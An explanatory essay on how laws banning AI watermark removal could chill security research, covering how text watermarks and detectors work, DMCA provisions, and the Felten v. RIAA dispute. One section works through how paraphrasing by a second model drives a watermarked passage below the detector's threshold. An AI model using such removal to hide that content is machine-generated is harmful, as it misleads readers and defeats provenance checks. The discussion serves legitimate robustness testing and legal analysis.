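# How bans on removing AI watermarks could deter security research

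## AI watermarks and the laws against removing them

An AI watermark is a hidden pattern that a generative AI system places in the pixels of an image, the sound of a recording or the word choices of a text. A program that knows the pattern can find it and report that the content probably came from that system. Watermarks have become common since August 2026, when the European Union began to require AI providers to mark what their systems generate. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, counts about 190 organisations behind the EU's code of practice on marking, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Bergmann also found programs for removing the marks going viral on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

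Governments and AI companies have started to ban the removal of AI watermarks. But security researchers also remove watermarks, because they have to attack them to test how well they hold up. A similar ban in the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, forbids people to break the technical locks on films, music, software and other copyrighted works. Researchers who study those locks have had to take the law into account ever since.

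### Watermarks, signed metadata and detectors

People often use the word "watermark" for two techniques that fail in different ways. A watermark in the strict sense is embedded in the content itself. Signed metadata is a record of origin that software attaches to a file and digitally signs. "Provenance mark" is a convenient name for either.

The main standard for signed metadata comes from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials. The signing program computes a short fingerprint of the file, joins it to the statement of origin and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has since altered the file or the record. C2PA (2025) describes these records as tamper-evident but concedes that they are not a cure-all for misinformation.

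Tamper-evident records can still be easy to lose. *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a help page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ordinary acts that strip metadata from a file. Many social platforms also discard metadata on upload. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, describes sturdier "durable" credentials, which add a watermark and a fingerprint-matching system so that someone who finds a stripped copy can recover the lost record.

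Text is harder to watermark than pictures because it has no spare detail in which to hide a pattern. The usual method hides the pattern in the choice of words. A language model writes one word at a time (strictly one token, a word or part of one), and usually several candidates would do equally well. The model normally uses a random number to choose among them. With a watermark, the choice instead depends on a secret key and the preceding few words, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether they fit the pattern. Claude's version derives from SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. The method can't add the pattern where only one word is right, as in arithmetic, much code or the title of a book.

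A detector is software that determines whether a mark is present. *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (Goedecke, 2026) gives a simplified account of the method. Each word gets a score that depends on the words before it, the generator is more likely to pick high-scoring words from among the likely candidates, and the detector adds up the scores for the whole passage. A suspiciously high total suggests that a machine wrote the passage. Since the detector needs the key, the provider decides who may run it. Anthropic has opened its text detector only to eligible organisations, including regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers.

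### One passage, before and after removal

Suppose the key divides the possible words at each position into two equal halves, a "favoured" list and the rest, and the generator leans towards the favoured words. (Real schemes use finer scores, but the statistics are similar.) A person who has never seen the key writes 200 words. Each has an even chance of being on the favoured list, so the detector expects 100 favoured words. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance alone typically moves the count, is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07. The detector then computes

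score = (number of favoured words − 100) / 7.07

A watermarked passage has 130 favoured words. Its score is 30/7.07, or 4.24, which is above the detector's threshold of 4, so the detector counts it as marked. Unmarked human text would cross that threshold by chance roughly once in 30,000 passages, which is why it is set so high.

A researcher then asks a second language model, one without a watermark, to rewrite the passage. The new version has the same meaning and length, but only 114 of its 200 words are favoured. The score drops to 14/7.07, or 1.98, and the watermark counts as removed. Unmarked text would reach 114 only about three times in a hundred, so a trace of the watermark remains, but that error rate is too high for a detector that has to avoid false accusations.

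The same figures show roughly how much work removal takes. Someone without the key replaces words without knowing which are favoured. A replacement is favoured half the time, while 65 per cent of the original words were, so each swap lowers the count by 0.15 on average, and a fall of 16 takes about 107 swaps. In practice it takes fewer, because changing a word also changes the favoured lists for the words after it. With the key, 16 well-chosen swaps would produce the same fall, and two would be enough to change the verdict, since 128 favoured words give a score of 3.96. A passage twice as long with the same share of favoured words scores 6.0, so two swaps would not change the verdict.

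Robustness is how well a mark survives ordinary editing and deliberate attack. To measure it, a tester has to repeat what the researcher did with the 200 words many times and count how many passages still score above 4. If a study finds that paraphrasing defeats a mark in 90 cases out of 100, someone removed the mark 90 times. That person probably also wrote a program to do it, which other scientists will want in order to check the result. Security specialists use the terms adversarial testing and red-teaming for trying to defeat a safeguard in order to measure or improve it. For watermarks, this means removing the mark and, usually, sharing the means of removal.

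### Four kinds of rule

The same experiment fares differently depending on how a lawmaker or company phrases the prohibition.

An act ban prohibits removing or circumventing a protection oneself. Each of the 90 removals would break it unless an exception applied, even if the researcher worked on private files and deleted them the same evening.

A tool ban prohibits making, offering or distributing the means of removing watermarks. It mainly affects publication. A researcher might be allowed to run an experiment but not to release the code, and it can be unclear how detailed a written description must be before it counts as a tool. The practical argument for tool bans is that one good, freely available program lets thousands of people remove watermarks who could never have worked out how to do it themselves.

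Legislators can narrow either ban by making removal unlawful only when the person intends to deceive others or do harm. This exempts most researchers in principle, but the outcome of a dispute would then depend on motive. A plaintiff can always allege a bad motive, and the researcher may win only after months of letters between lawyers.

Even without a law, an AI company can use its terms of use to forbid customers from tampering with watermarks or probing the detector, and can close the account of anyone who does. Losing an account is milder than being sued, but researchers depend on the company for both watermarked text to test and a detector to score it, and the company can withdraw both without having to justify its decision to a judge.

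Any ban on removing AI watermarks can stop research even if no case reaches court. A chilling effect occurs when people give up, delay or keep secret lawful and useful work because they fear legal trouble. A ban has this effect if it leads a graduate student to drop a permitted experiment, but not if it drives unlawful sellers of watermark-removal software out of business. Doubt about the law can be enough to deter researchers, and so can a letter like the one the music industry sent in 2001 to the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten about a paper on audio watermarks. The size of the effect is hard to establish because abandoned projects leave few traces.

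### What the DMCA forbids

The DMCA bans certain acts and certain tools, and has a separate rule on the labels that identify a work and its owner. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* reproduces these provisions, sections 1201 to 1205 of the federal copyright title.

| Provision | Kind of rule | What it covers | Statutory damages | Can the three-yearly process lift it? |
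|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1201(a)(1) | Act ban | Circumventing an access control | $200 to $2,500 per act | Yes |
| 1201(a)(2) | Tool ban | Means of circumventing an access control | $200 to $2,500 per device, product, offer or service | No |
| 1201(b) | Tool ban | Means of defeating a measure that protects a copyright owner's right, such as a lock against copying | $200 to $2,500 per device, product, offer or service | No |
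| 1202(b) | Act ban and distribution ban, with a knowledge test | Removing copyright management information, or distributing works without it | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation | No |

The scope of Section 1201(a)(1) depends on the definitions of "access control" and "circumvent". An access control is a measure that, in its ordinary operation, requires a person to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Examples include a password on an electronic book and the encryption on a film disc. To circumvent an access control is to decrypt, avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair it without the owner's authority, whether or not the person copies the work or intends to.

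The tool bans apply to anyone who makes, imports, offers to the public, provides or otherwise traffics in a product or service that is designed mainly for circumvention, has little other commercial purpose, or is marketed for circumvention. Congress banned the act of circumvention only for access controls. A person who defeats a copying lock at home therefore does not violate section 1201 by doing so, though the copying may infringe copyright. The person who supplied the program may well have violated section 1201(b).

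Section 1202 concerns copyright management information, such as a work's title, the names of its author and owner, and its terms of use. Section 1202(a) forbids knowingly supplying false information of this kind with intent to assist infringement. Section 1202(b) forbids removing or altering the genuine information, or distributing works knowing that someone has removed it.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue, and can choose the statutory damages in the table instead of proving a financial loss. These damages add up quickly for research that repeats the same act. Stripping 1,000 files would cost at least $2.5 million under section 1202 if a court treated each file as a violation, and 1,000 circumventions would cost at least $200,000 under section 1201(a)(1). The court can triple the award against someone who offends again within three years of a judgment. It can also reduce or cancel the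 award if the violator had no reason to know that the conduct was unlawful, and must cancel it if that violator is a nonprofit library, archive or educational institution. Courts can also issue injunctions and order the destruction of devices.

Criminal liability is narrower. Under section 1204, a prosecutor must show that the person acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum penalty for a first offence is a $500,000 fine and five years in prison, and both figures double for later offences. The section exempts nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions, but not start-ups that sell robustness tests.

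Congress foresaw that the ban on the act of circumventing access controls might hinder lawful uses, so it created a procedure for granting exemptions. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt users of a particular class of works if the ban harms, or is likely to harm, their ability to make noninfringing uses. The Librarian acts on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, and weighs factors that include the effect on scholarship and research. The next round is due in 2027, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026).

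An exemption granted under section 1201(a)(1) applies only to that provision, because section 1201(a)(1)(E) bars its use as a defence to a claim under any other. The exemption can therefore allow a researcher to break a digital lock, but not to offer the lock-breaking program to others. Section 1201 also contains permanent exceptions for encryption research and security testing, each with its own conditions.

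### Whether the DMCA already covers AI watermarks

Copyright law's bans on removal probably don't cover a watermark like Claude's, but they probably do cover some signed metadata, at least as far as the definition of copyright management information goes. The recent rulings on these bans concern other technologies, so the argument has to rely on analogy.

A watermark does not control access to a text, since anyone can read the text without a key. Nor does it prevent anyone from copying the text, so it does not fit the definition in section 1201(b) either. On 15 December 2025, in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, District Judge Stein in New York reached a comparable result for robots.txt, a small file that website owners use to ask automated crawlers to stay away. Stein held, as Barry Sookman (2025) reports, that crawling a site in defiance of that file does not violate the anti-circumvention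 provisions. The case for treating a watermark as an access control is weaker still, since a watermark does not even contain a request to stay out.

The mark could fall within section 1201 if a phone or platform refused to open files without a valid one. The mark would then be part of the process a person must go through to access the work, and tampering with it might amount to circumvention. Separately, the detector is a computer program and can be protected by copyright. A researcher who got past a login to extract the secret key could be circumventing an access control on the detector, whatever the legal status of the watermark.

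Whether a provenance mark is copyright management information depends on what it conveys. Section 1202(c) lists information that identifies the work, such as its title, or identifies its author, its owner or certain performers. It also lists terms of use, and numbers, symbols or links that refer to any of this information. Claude's text watermark indicates only that Claude was probably involved in writing the text. Anthropic states that the watermark does not indicate ownership or authorship and that nobody can trace it to a user.

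A Fifth Circuit decision of 27 August 2026 makes it harder to argue that a statistical watermark is copyright management information. A newspaper publisher had argued that the web addresses of its articles were such information, because they contained the headline and the publisher's name. In *Emmerich Newspapers, Incorporated v. Particle Media, Incorporated*, Judge Stephen Higginson (2026) accepted that an address could qualify, but only if it clearly conveyed the characteristics that the statute requires, because addresses serve a functional purpose. The court sent the case back for the facts to be decided. A statistical pattern that names nobody and that only a keyholder can read seems unlikely to meet that standard. A plaintiff's best reply is probably that the watermark is "other information identifying the work", but "made with Claude" applies to millions of texts and so doesn't identify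 any particular one.

Content Credentials, by contrast, can include an author's name in digital form. Camera makers and the makers of photo-editing software use the same standard as Anthropic, and deleting a credential that names the photographer from a file would count as removing copyright management information. The watermark in a durable credential is meant to lead back to the signed record, so if that record names an author, the clause on symbols and links could cover the watermark too. Section 1202(c)(8) also lets the Register of Copyrights add other kinds of information to the definition by regulation.

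Marked content may not have any copyright because, as Bergmann notes, neither the United States nor the European Union accepts an AI system as an author. Section 1201 applies only to measures on works that copyright protects. Section 1202(b) requires a connection to an infringement, and Bersh (2026) concludes in *Beyond Infringement*, a note in the *Stanford Law Review*, that nobody can meet that requirement if nobody can infringe the work. A poem that Claude wrote from a one-line prompt would probably fall outside both sections.

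However, much watermarked content also includes human work. Claude's translation of a novel carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word, but a living author may own the copyright in the original. An illustrator may rework a generated image until much of it is human expression. A researcher who generates test passages from scratch therefore faces less legal risk than one who gathers watermarked material from the web, even though the web material would be a more realistic test.

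Researchers' strongest protection is the double scienter requirement of section 1202(b), which sets two conditions on a person's state of mind. First, the person must remove copyright management information intentionally or, in distribution cases, know that someone removed it without authority. Second, the person must know, or in a civil case have reasonable grounds to know, that the conduct will induce, enable, facilitate or conceal a copyright infringement. A robustness test meets the first condition because it removes the watermark on purpose, but it rarely meets the second because the stripped copies stay in the laboratory. Someone who removes a watermark to pass off an AI-written essay as their own may be dishonest, but they are concealing the use of AI, not a copyright infringement.

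Courts have rejected claims for lack of evidence that the defendant had the required knowledge or intent. The Second Circuit affirmed a judgment for a stock-image platform on this ground in a photographer's suit, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary, *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc*. Publishing code that removes watermarks is riskier than running a closed test, because a plaintiff could argue that the author had reasonable grounds to foresee that infringers would use it, particularly if the code also strips photographers' names.

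The meaning of "removing" has also become clearer. Plaintiffs once seldom used section 1202 (Crusey, 2025, *Section 1202(b) and AI*), but suits against AI developers have revived it. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), programmers alleged that the coding assistants Copilot and Codex could reproduce their code without its licence and attribution. Judge Eric Miller, writing for the Ninth Circuit, rejected the claim on 16 September because, on the programmers' own allegations, the assistants produced new works that had never contained this information, rather than removing it from a copy of an existing protected work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result as the defeat of an attempt to stretch a narrow provision (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*).

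Miller's distinction applies differently to different attacks on provenance marks. Deleting a credential from a photograph removes it from an existing copy, but when a second model rewords a marked text, as Goedecke describes, the result looks more like a new text that never contained the watermark. The comparison with Copilot is open to challenge, because the second model works directly from the marked text, whereas Copilot drew on patterns from its training.

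Fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as research and criticism, is a less certain defence. A federal judge in California held in *Kadrey v. Meta* in June 2025 that a fair use cannot further an infringement and so cannot violate section 1202. A New Jersey court had held the opposite in 2015. Bersh agrees with the New Jersey court's logic and gives the example of a teacher who lawfully copies a textbook chapter for a class without the author's name. A student who later sells the chapter infringes copyright, and the missing name makes that easier. The same objection would apply to a public dataset of stripped photographs.

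A DMCA claim against someone who tests AI watermarks would usually be weak, but it could still be expensive to defeat. Unlike in an ordinary infringement suit, the plaintiff would not need to have registered a copyright. Bersh found that courts often skip whether the work is copyrighted at all, and apply the knowledge test so loosely that it does little to limit liability. A researcher with a good defense on every point might still have to litigate, with at least $2,500 per violation at stake.

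## The music industry's watermark challenge and Felten v. RIAA

In April 2001 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the US record companies, warned Edward Felten of Princeton that publishing his team's research on watermarks could bring legal action under the DMCA. Felten's nine-person team had removed the watermarks from music clips at the invitation of an industry group that was considering adopting them. The dispute is the closest precedent for a threat against someone who tests AI watermarks.

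### An invitation to remove watermarks

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) was a consortium of about 180 companies in music, consumer electronics and software. It wanted music players to recognise and refuse pirated copies of new releases. Most of the candidate technologies were audio watermarks, which add a faint sound to a recording. *Declaration of Edward Felten* (2001) explains that a good watermark has to be inaudible to listeners, easy for a detector to read and impossible to remove without spoiling the music.

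On 6 September 2000 SDMI's executive director, Leonardo Chiariglione, published an open letter asking the public to test the candidate technologies and offering up to $10,000 for success. "Attack the proposed technologies. Crack them," he wrote, as quoted in Townley's *Hack Your Way To Ten Grand* (2000). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called for a boycott. Its lawyers had warned that contestants might expose themselves to DMCA suits, according to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions about Felten & USENIX v. RIAA Legal Case*.

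The contest ran for about three weeks from 15 September and covered six technologies, labelled A to F. A, B, C and F were watermarks, while D and E were meant to stop people from playing a hit single apart from the rest of its CD. For each watermark, contestants could download three clips: a piece of music without the watermark, the same piece with it, and a different piece in watermarked form only. They could compare the first two to see what the watermark had changed, then try to remove it from the third. To check an attempt, they uploaded the result to an "oracle", a program on SDMI's website that reported whether it still detected a watermark. *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, Wu and colleagues, 2001), the paper that Felten's team eventually published, reports that contestants had no documentation and no direct access to the detector.

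The team consisted of five people from Princeton, three from Rice University and Drew Dean of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The oracle accepted their attacks on all four watermarks. They believed they had also defeated D, but its oracle was faulty, and they did not attack E because they lacked information about it, as EFF (2001) set out in the complaint it later filed for them. They also ran two controls, in which the oracle rejected clips with perfect sound and an intact watermark, and clips with no watermark but poor sound. Acceptance therefore meant that the oracle had found no watermark and that the sound was good enough.

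SDMI announced a much better result for its technologies, recognising only two successes out of 447 submissions, both against the same technology, according to HITS Daily Double, a music trade publication. The results differ partly because the two sides counted different things. SDMI held a second round to see whether attacks would work on other music, but Felten's team didn't take part because they expected to learn nothing from it. Felten offered to repeat the attacks on fresh clips under the original conditions, but SDMI declined. Another team reported in January 2001 that it too had defeated all four watermarks, in a statement reproduced by Webster (2001), in *JulienStern.org*. It is therefore fairly certain that a skilled attacker could strip each watermark from a sample clip. It is less clear how reliably the same methods would have worked on any song, because SDMI turned down the test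 Felten offered.

### The prize and the right to publish

Before downloading the clips, contestants had to accept a "click-through agreement" on SDMI's website. SDMI offered $10,000 for each technology, to be shared among the people who defeated it. To collect, a winner had to sign a second contract, hand over all intellectual property in the attack and keep its details secret. Contestants who turned down the money did not have to sign anything more.

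Felten's team turned down the prize so that they could publish, and Felten declared that they would not have entered if they had thought the agreement prohibited publication. The agreement permitted attacks on the sample files during the contest and reserved the companies' rights under the DMCA for any act it did not expressly authorise. It contained no clear statement that people who declined the prize were free to publish. The researchers took this omission to mean that they could publish, but the industry's lawyers would take it as a prohibition.

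The contest's terms also made the research worse. Once the contest closed, SDMI switched off the oracles and the team could no longer use the clips. Scientists often discover small gaps in their experiments while writing them up, and Felten's team had to work around theirs. A researcher who tests an AI company's watermark through the company's own detector depends on the company for access in the same way.

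The DMCA had already affected the paper by then. A New York judge had recently ruled against a magazine that posted a program for decrypting DVDs, so the team left all code, and even code-like descriptions of their algorithms, out of the first version. Felten thought this made the paper worse. The Information Hiding Workshop, an academic meeting in Pittsburgh, still accepted it in February 2001 and scheduled the talk for 26 April. One reviewer called the paper a "tour de force".

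### The letter of 9 April 2001

One of the watermarks belonged to Verance, which was already selling it for DVD-Audio discs. Felten sent Verance an advance copy of the paper on 31 March. Verance's chief technologist, Joseph Winograd, replied on 6 April that the paper gave unnecessary numerical detail, such as frequencies, which might help people circumvent the technology. Winograd had also alerted SDMI, and on 9 April its secretary, Matthew Oppenheim, who was also a senior vice president of the RIAA, wrote to Felten.

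Oppenheim (2001), in *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, based his legal theory on the click-through agreement. He argued that SDMI had waived its rights, including possible DMCA claims, only for attacks on the sample files during the contest. In his view, publication was outside the waiver because the agreement did not expressly authorise anyone to disclose what they had learned, so publishing could bring "enforcement actions" under the DMCA. He added that the paper would encourage others to attack copyrighted music outside the contest, which would put the team in breach of the agreement.

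In the letter, Oppenheim accepted that the researchers' motives were scientific, but he urged them to withdraw the paper and make sure that the workshop's copies were destroyed. He sent copies of the letter to the workshop's programme chair, the commanding officer of the Naval Research Laboratory, where the chair worked, Princeton's general counsel, and the head of Felten's department.

This theory was incomplete because a waiver matters only for conduct that would otherwise be unlawful, and Oppenheim cited no DMCA provision that prohibits publishing a paper. In a conference call on 23 April, Verance's outside lawyer, Bruce Turnbull, argued that a paper could fall under the tool ban because describing a technology in print might amount to supplying it. He also invoked the rules on copyright management information. Verance's chairman, David Leibowitz, thought the researchers had broken the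 law merely by submitting the paper. *Plaintiffs' Brief in Opposition to RIAA, SMDI And Verance's Motion To Dismiss* (Tien, Scarselli and Barber, 2001) cites Rice University's general counsel for these accounts, so they represent the researchers' side.

Winograd and Felten tried to agree on a version of the paper that Verance could accept. Winograd asked for 25 changes, including the removal of whole diagrams. More than half of the changes concerned technologies other than Verance's. Felten, who by then had published more than fifty papers, expected any respectable conference to reject what remained.

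The workshop's organisers were also worried. On 19 April the programme chair, Ira Moskowitz, announced that he would drop the paper unless everyone involved agreed to its presentation by 23 April. The industry did not agree, and Moskowitz dropped it. The rest of the committee restored it the next day, but by then the authors had their own reasons to withdraw. Rice had hired outside lawyers because it expected a suit, and Dean knew that Xerox would not pay for a defence.

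The authors withdrew the paper, and Felten announced the decision at the workshop on 26 April. He explained that litigation is costly and uncertain whatever the merits of the other side's case, as Salon's *Is the RIAA running scared?* reported. Oppenheim responded the same day that SDMI had no plans to sue the authors and never had. Verance did not join the statement. Felten regarded the statement as public relations because it went to the press and not to the researchers, and it contained no promise about the future.

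### The lawsuit and the judge's reasons

On 6 June 2001 EFF sued the RIAA, SDMI, Verance and the US Attorney General in federal court in New Jersey. It represented eight of the nine researchers and USENIX, an association of computing professionals that had accepted the paper for its August security symposium. The plaintiffs asked the court to declare that publishing the work was lawful and that applying the DMCA to scientific publication would violate the First Amendment. USENIX had particular reason to worry because criminal liability under the DMCA requires a commercial motive, and it earned most of its income from conferences.

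The suit also covered two works by Min Wu, who had just finished a doctorate at Princeton: a shorter conference paper on the contest and a chapter of her dissertation. Nobody in the industry had mentioned either. Wu's supervisor tried to withdraw the conference paper anyway, but the organisers had already burned the proceedings onto CDs. Wu took the chapter off her website on 17 May, after a university lawyer told her that leaving it there would be risky.

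After the suit began, the industry promised not to sue over the team's paper or Wu's two works. The promise covered translations and trivial corrections, but not substantial revisions or the researchers' future papers. These limits mattered to Wu, who was negotiating a book based on the dissertation. The two sides drafted an agreement with this promise, but the industry's lawyers would not sign unless the researchers dropped the case.

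The team presented the paper at the USENIX symposium in Washington in August, nearly sixteen weeks after the original date. This version included two sections of code. Felten explained that leaving the code out had not prevented a threat, so there was no longer any reason to omit it.

Judge Garrett Brown dismissed the case on 28 November 2001, giving his reasons orally (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA*, 2001). Federal courts may decide only real disputes between opposing parties, and Brown found none. The industry had repeatedly denied any intention to sue over the existing papers, and the Attorney General had not threatened anyone. Nobody could tell whether an unwritten paper would violate the law. Brown compared the researchers to a borrower who wants a court to rule in advance that no future loan application will count as bank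 fraud.

The researchers argued that fear of a suit injured them by restraining their speech. Brown replied that even a First Amendment case requires a real and immediate threat that lasts throughout the litigation, and that the researchers' fear had to be objectively reasonable. The researchers saw themselves as modern Galileos, but Brown thought they were more like "modern day Don Quixotes", frightened by windmills. He said they could take their objections to the statute to Congress.

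Brown remarked that the researchers' conduct was "clearly not covered by the Act", which matched the Attorney General's reading. The remark is useful to anyone who receives a similar letter, but it settles little because Brown had already found that the court lacked the power to hear the case. Brown also declined to guess whether future papers would violate the DMCA, or whether its exceptions for encryption research and security testing would apply.

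The most difficult item was Tiny Warp, a program the team had used to defeat technology F. The researchers' lawyer, Gino Scarselli, told the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey that the program was ready for publication and that the DMCA certainly prohibited publishing it. The industry had not threatened to sue over the program. Brown did not discuss it separately, but did contrast the researchers with Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer then under indictment over a program that removed restrictions from electronic books and was offered for sale to the public. Brown gave little guidance for a scientist who falls somewhere between the two by giving working code to anyone who wants it.

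In February 2002 the researchers decided not to appeal. They cited assurances from the government, the industry and the court that the threats would not be repeated, according to EFF's case file index, *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al*.

### Would the claims have succeeded?

A DMCA claim against the paper would probably have failed, though the researchers' position was weaker on other points. Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, examined the question in a talk at the next USENIX security symposium, *Implications of DMCA Anti-Circumvention Rules For Research & Innovation* (Samuelson, 2002). Her slide on Felten's case, which USENIX has kept online, briefly covers the main provisions.

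Samuelson thought the authors had a good First Amendment defence and that a court was unlikely to accept Turnbull's claim that the paper was a "technology". The tool ban's tests of design and marketing support this view, since the team wrote the paper to report an experiment. Turnbull's argument gets stronger as a publication comes closer to a working program. The paper's first version contained no code, the USENIX version contained some, and Tiny Warp was only code. A tool ban therefore threatens AI watermark researchers most when they release their code.

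The act ban depended on permission, and SDMI had invited everyone to attack its clips. Samuelson considered this invitation very important. Without it, the team might have violated the ban by reverse engineering the watermarks, even if they had never built a tool. Samuelson's warning applies mainly to later researchers, because Congress had postponed the act ban until 28 October 2000, almost three weeks after the contest closed. People who test AI watermarks today often have no such invitation.

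Samuelson pointed out that it was also unclear whether the watermarks controlled access or copying. Verance advertised its watermark for both purposes. SDMI's specification controlled copying by limiting the number of usable copies of a song, but SDMI also hoped to support rentals and free trials, which require a player to control access. The answer would have changed the researchers' defences. If the watermark was a copy control, they were free to remove it themselves, but supplying a tool was illegal and the exception for encryption research could not excuse it. If it was an access control, the law banned both the removal and the tool, but the exception might have excused both.

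Under the DMCA, a plaintiff suing over an AI watermark would have more trouble than Verance would have had, because AI watermarks usually control neither access nor copying. That would not matter under a new law that directly banned removing them.

The exception for encryption research was a poor fit. Encryption scrambles a work so that nobody can use it without a key, while a watermark hides a signal in music that remains playable. Samuelson thought the researchers had some chance of persuading a court to stretch the exception, but noted that watermarks are not encryption. EFF objected that the exception also required researchers to seek authorisation before testing and let them circulate their results only to a limited audience. Felten later called the exception "all but useless", in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *DMCA As Censorship*, and complained that Congress seemed to have written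 it without consulting any researchers.

That exception would not have helped against Turnbull's other claim, about copyright management information, because it does not apply to section 1202. But that claim had its own weakness, because section 1202(b) requires a link to copyright infringement. The team had removed watermarks from clips that SDMI supplied for that purpose, and they wanted to distribute a paper rather than music.

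Oppenheim's argument about the click-through agreement did not depend on the DMCA. The agreement prohibited contestants from attacking protected music outside the contest. Felten's team had not done this, so Oppenheim had to argue that they would breach the agreement by helping others to do it. The researchers asked for a declaration that they had kept to the agreement, but the case ended before any judge considered the point.

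### What the threat cost

The industry could fairly point out that nobody was sued or prosecuted, and that the public did not have to wait for the results. Someone had leaked a draft of the paper online on 20 April, six days before the planned talk, and the other team that defeated the watermarks had posted a detailed account of one of its attacks in January. The Attorney General's lawyers argued that people who publish some of their work and hold back the rest cannot really fear prosecution. But the letter embarrassed the industry, and Salon suggested that the letter had also given opponents of the DMCA a new argument just before the appeal over the DVD program was to be heard.

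Felten declared in August 2001 that his research had virtually stopped since the threatening letter arrived, and that he had spent much more time defending his right to publish than doing the research and writing the paper combined. He had also become reluctant to recommend similar topics to graduate students, who need publications to find jobs. According to Tien and colleagues, the organisers of the Information Hiding Workshop planned to hold the next one in Europe because of the DMCA.

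These statements call for some caution because the researchers made them in a lawsuit they could win only by showing that the threat had harmed them. Wu's chapter is stronger evidence because she took it down three weeks before the suit began, although nobody had threatened her over it. Brown saw the lack of a threat as a reason to dismiss her claim, but her decision also shows how a letter to one researcher can lead another to withdraw work that was probably lawful.

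Such a letter would probably affect most researchers more than the sixteen-week delay suggests. Felten's team had support from the general counsels of two universities, free representation from EFF and a second conference that agreed to review the paper after its deadline. They still could not get a ruling on whether the paper was legal, because the industry's promise not to sue over the three works was enough to leave the court with no dispute to decide.

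## Other DMCA disputes and surveys of researchers

Judge Brown dismissed Felten's case without deciding whether the research was lawful, and one dispute could not show how much other work the DMCA had stopped. More evidence comes from five other disputes and from surveys that asked researchers what work they had given up.

| Dispute | What happened | Kind of DMCA claim | How far it went | Outcome |
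|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCSS, 2000–2001 | A magazine posted a program that decrypts DVDs | Tool ban | Civil suit | Injunction, upheld on appeal |
| Sklyarov and ElcomSoft, 2001–2002 | A company sold a program that unlocks e-books | Tool ban | Arrest and prosecution | Acquittal |
| SunnComm, 2003 | A student published a paper on a weak CD protection | Mainly act ban | Threat | Withdrawn within about a week |
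| Sony BMG, 2005 | Two researchers found dangerous software on music CDs | Act ban | Fear of a suit, but no threat | Publication delayed by almost a month |
| Apple v. Corellium, 2019–2023 | A company sold virtual iPhones for security testing | Tool ban | Civil suit | Settlement |

Every DMCA claim that reached a court concerned a tool, and none of the defendants was a university researcher. The two disputes that involved university researchers, SunnComm and Sony BMG, went no further than a legal threat or the fear of one.

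### Court cases over tools

CSS is the encryption that film studios put on DVDs, and DeCSS is a program that removes it. In late 1999 Eric Corley's magazine, *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, posted DeCSS on its website. Eight studios sued under section 1201(a)(2), and in January 2000 a New York court ordered the magazine to stop posting it. Corley then stepped up his linking to other sites that still offered the program. That August, Judge Lewis Kaplan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for the studios in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000).

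Corley's lawyers had relied on three exceptions that protect research. The exception for reverse engineering lets people circumvent a lock to make one program work with another, and the lawyers argued that programmers had written DeCSS to build a DVD player for the Linux operating system. Kaplan answered that only the person who did the reverse engineering may share the results, but Corley had copied the program from someone else's site. Even the programmers who wrote DeCSS could not have offered it to the general public. Kaplan rejected the exception for encryption research because Corley had not asked the studios for permission, had sent them no results and had posted DeCSS for everyone. The exception for security testing requires the system owner's authorisation, which Corley did not have, and DeCSS had nothing to do with testing computers or networks.

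Corley was an easy defendant to rule against, since he published a magazine and did no encryption research. Charles Sims, a lawyer for the studios, compared the case to an engineering course, where a teacher may explain how to build a gun but not hand one out, according to Internet News' *Entertainment Wins Rounds; Digital Copyright Fight Goes On*. But some of Kaplan's reasoning applies equally to scientists. He held that the motive for writing or posting a tool matters under the tool ban only where an exception makes it relevant. The encryption research exception lets a researcher share a tool only with collaborators and people checking the results, not with most readers of a paper.

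Kaplan also rejected fair use as a defence, because the studios had not sued Corley for copying films and Congress had deliberately left fair use out of the tool ban. His order covered links as well, at least where the person linking knows the program is unlawful and wants to spread it. The Second Circuit upheld the injunction, as Seltzer (2006) notes in *Anticircumvention, Tech Mandates, and "Trusted" Systems*. Researchers now often put their code on GitHub and link to it from their papers, so a similar ban on watermark-removal tools could cover both the code and the link.

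The government brought a criminal case under the tool ban in July 2001, when it arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, the programmer whom Judge Brown later contrasted with Felten's team. Sklyarov was in Las Vegas for the hacker convention Defcon. His employer, the Russian company ElcomSoft, sold a $99 program that bypassed the protection on Adobe's e-books, and Adobe had complained, according to Publishers Weekly's *Jury Acquits Elcomsoft in E-Book Hack Case* (2002). Sklyarov could not return to Russia until 13 December 2001 (EFF, 2002), and then had to testify against ElcomSoft.

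Bowman (2002) reported for CNET that ElcomSoft faced four charges of designing and marketing the program and one of conspiracy. On 17 December 2002, a jury in San Jose found the company not guilty on every count, according to EFF's *Jury Acquits Elcomsoft in eBook Copyright Case* (2002).

The acquittal gave other toolmakers little protection. The jury doubted that ElcomSoft had wilfully broken American law, and could acquit without finding that the program was lawful. A copyright owner suing for damages does not need to prove wilfulness, so ElcomSoft could still have lost a civil case over the same program.

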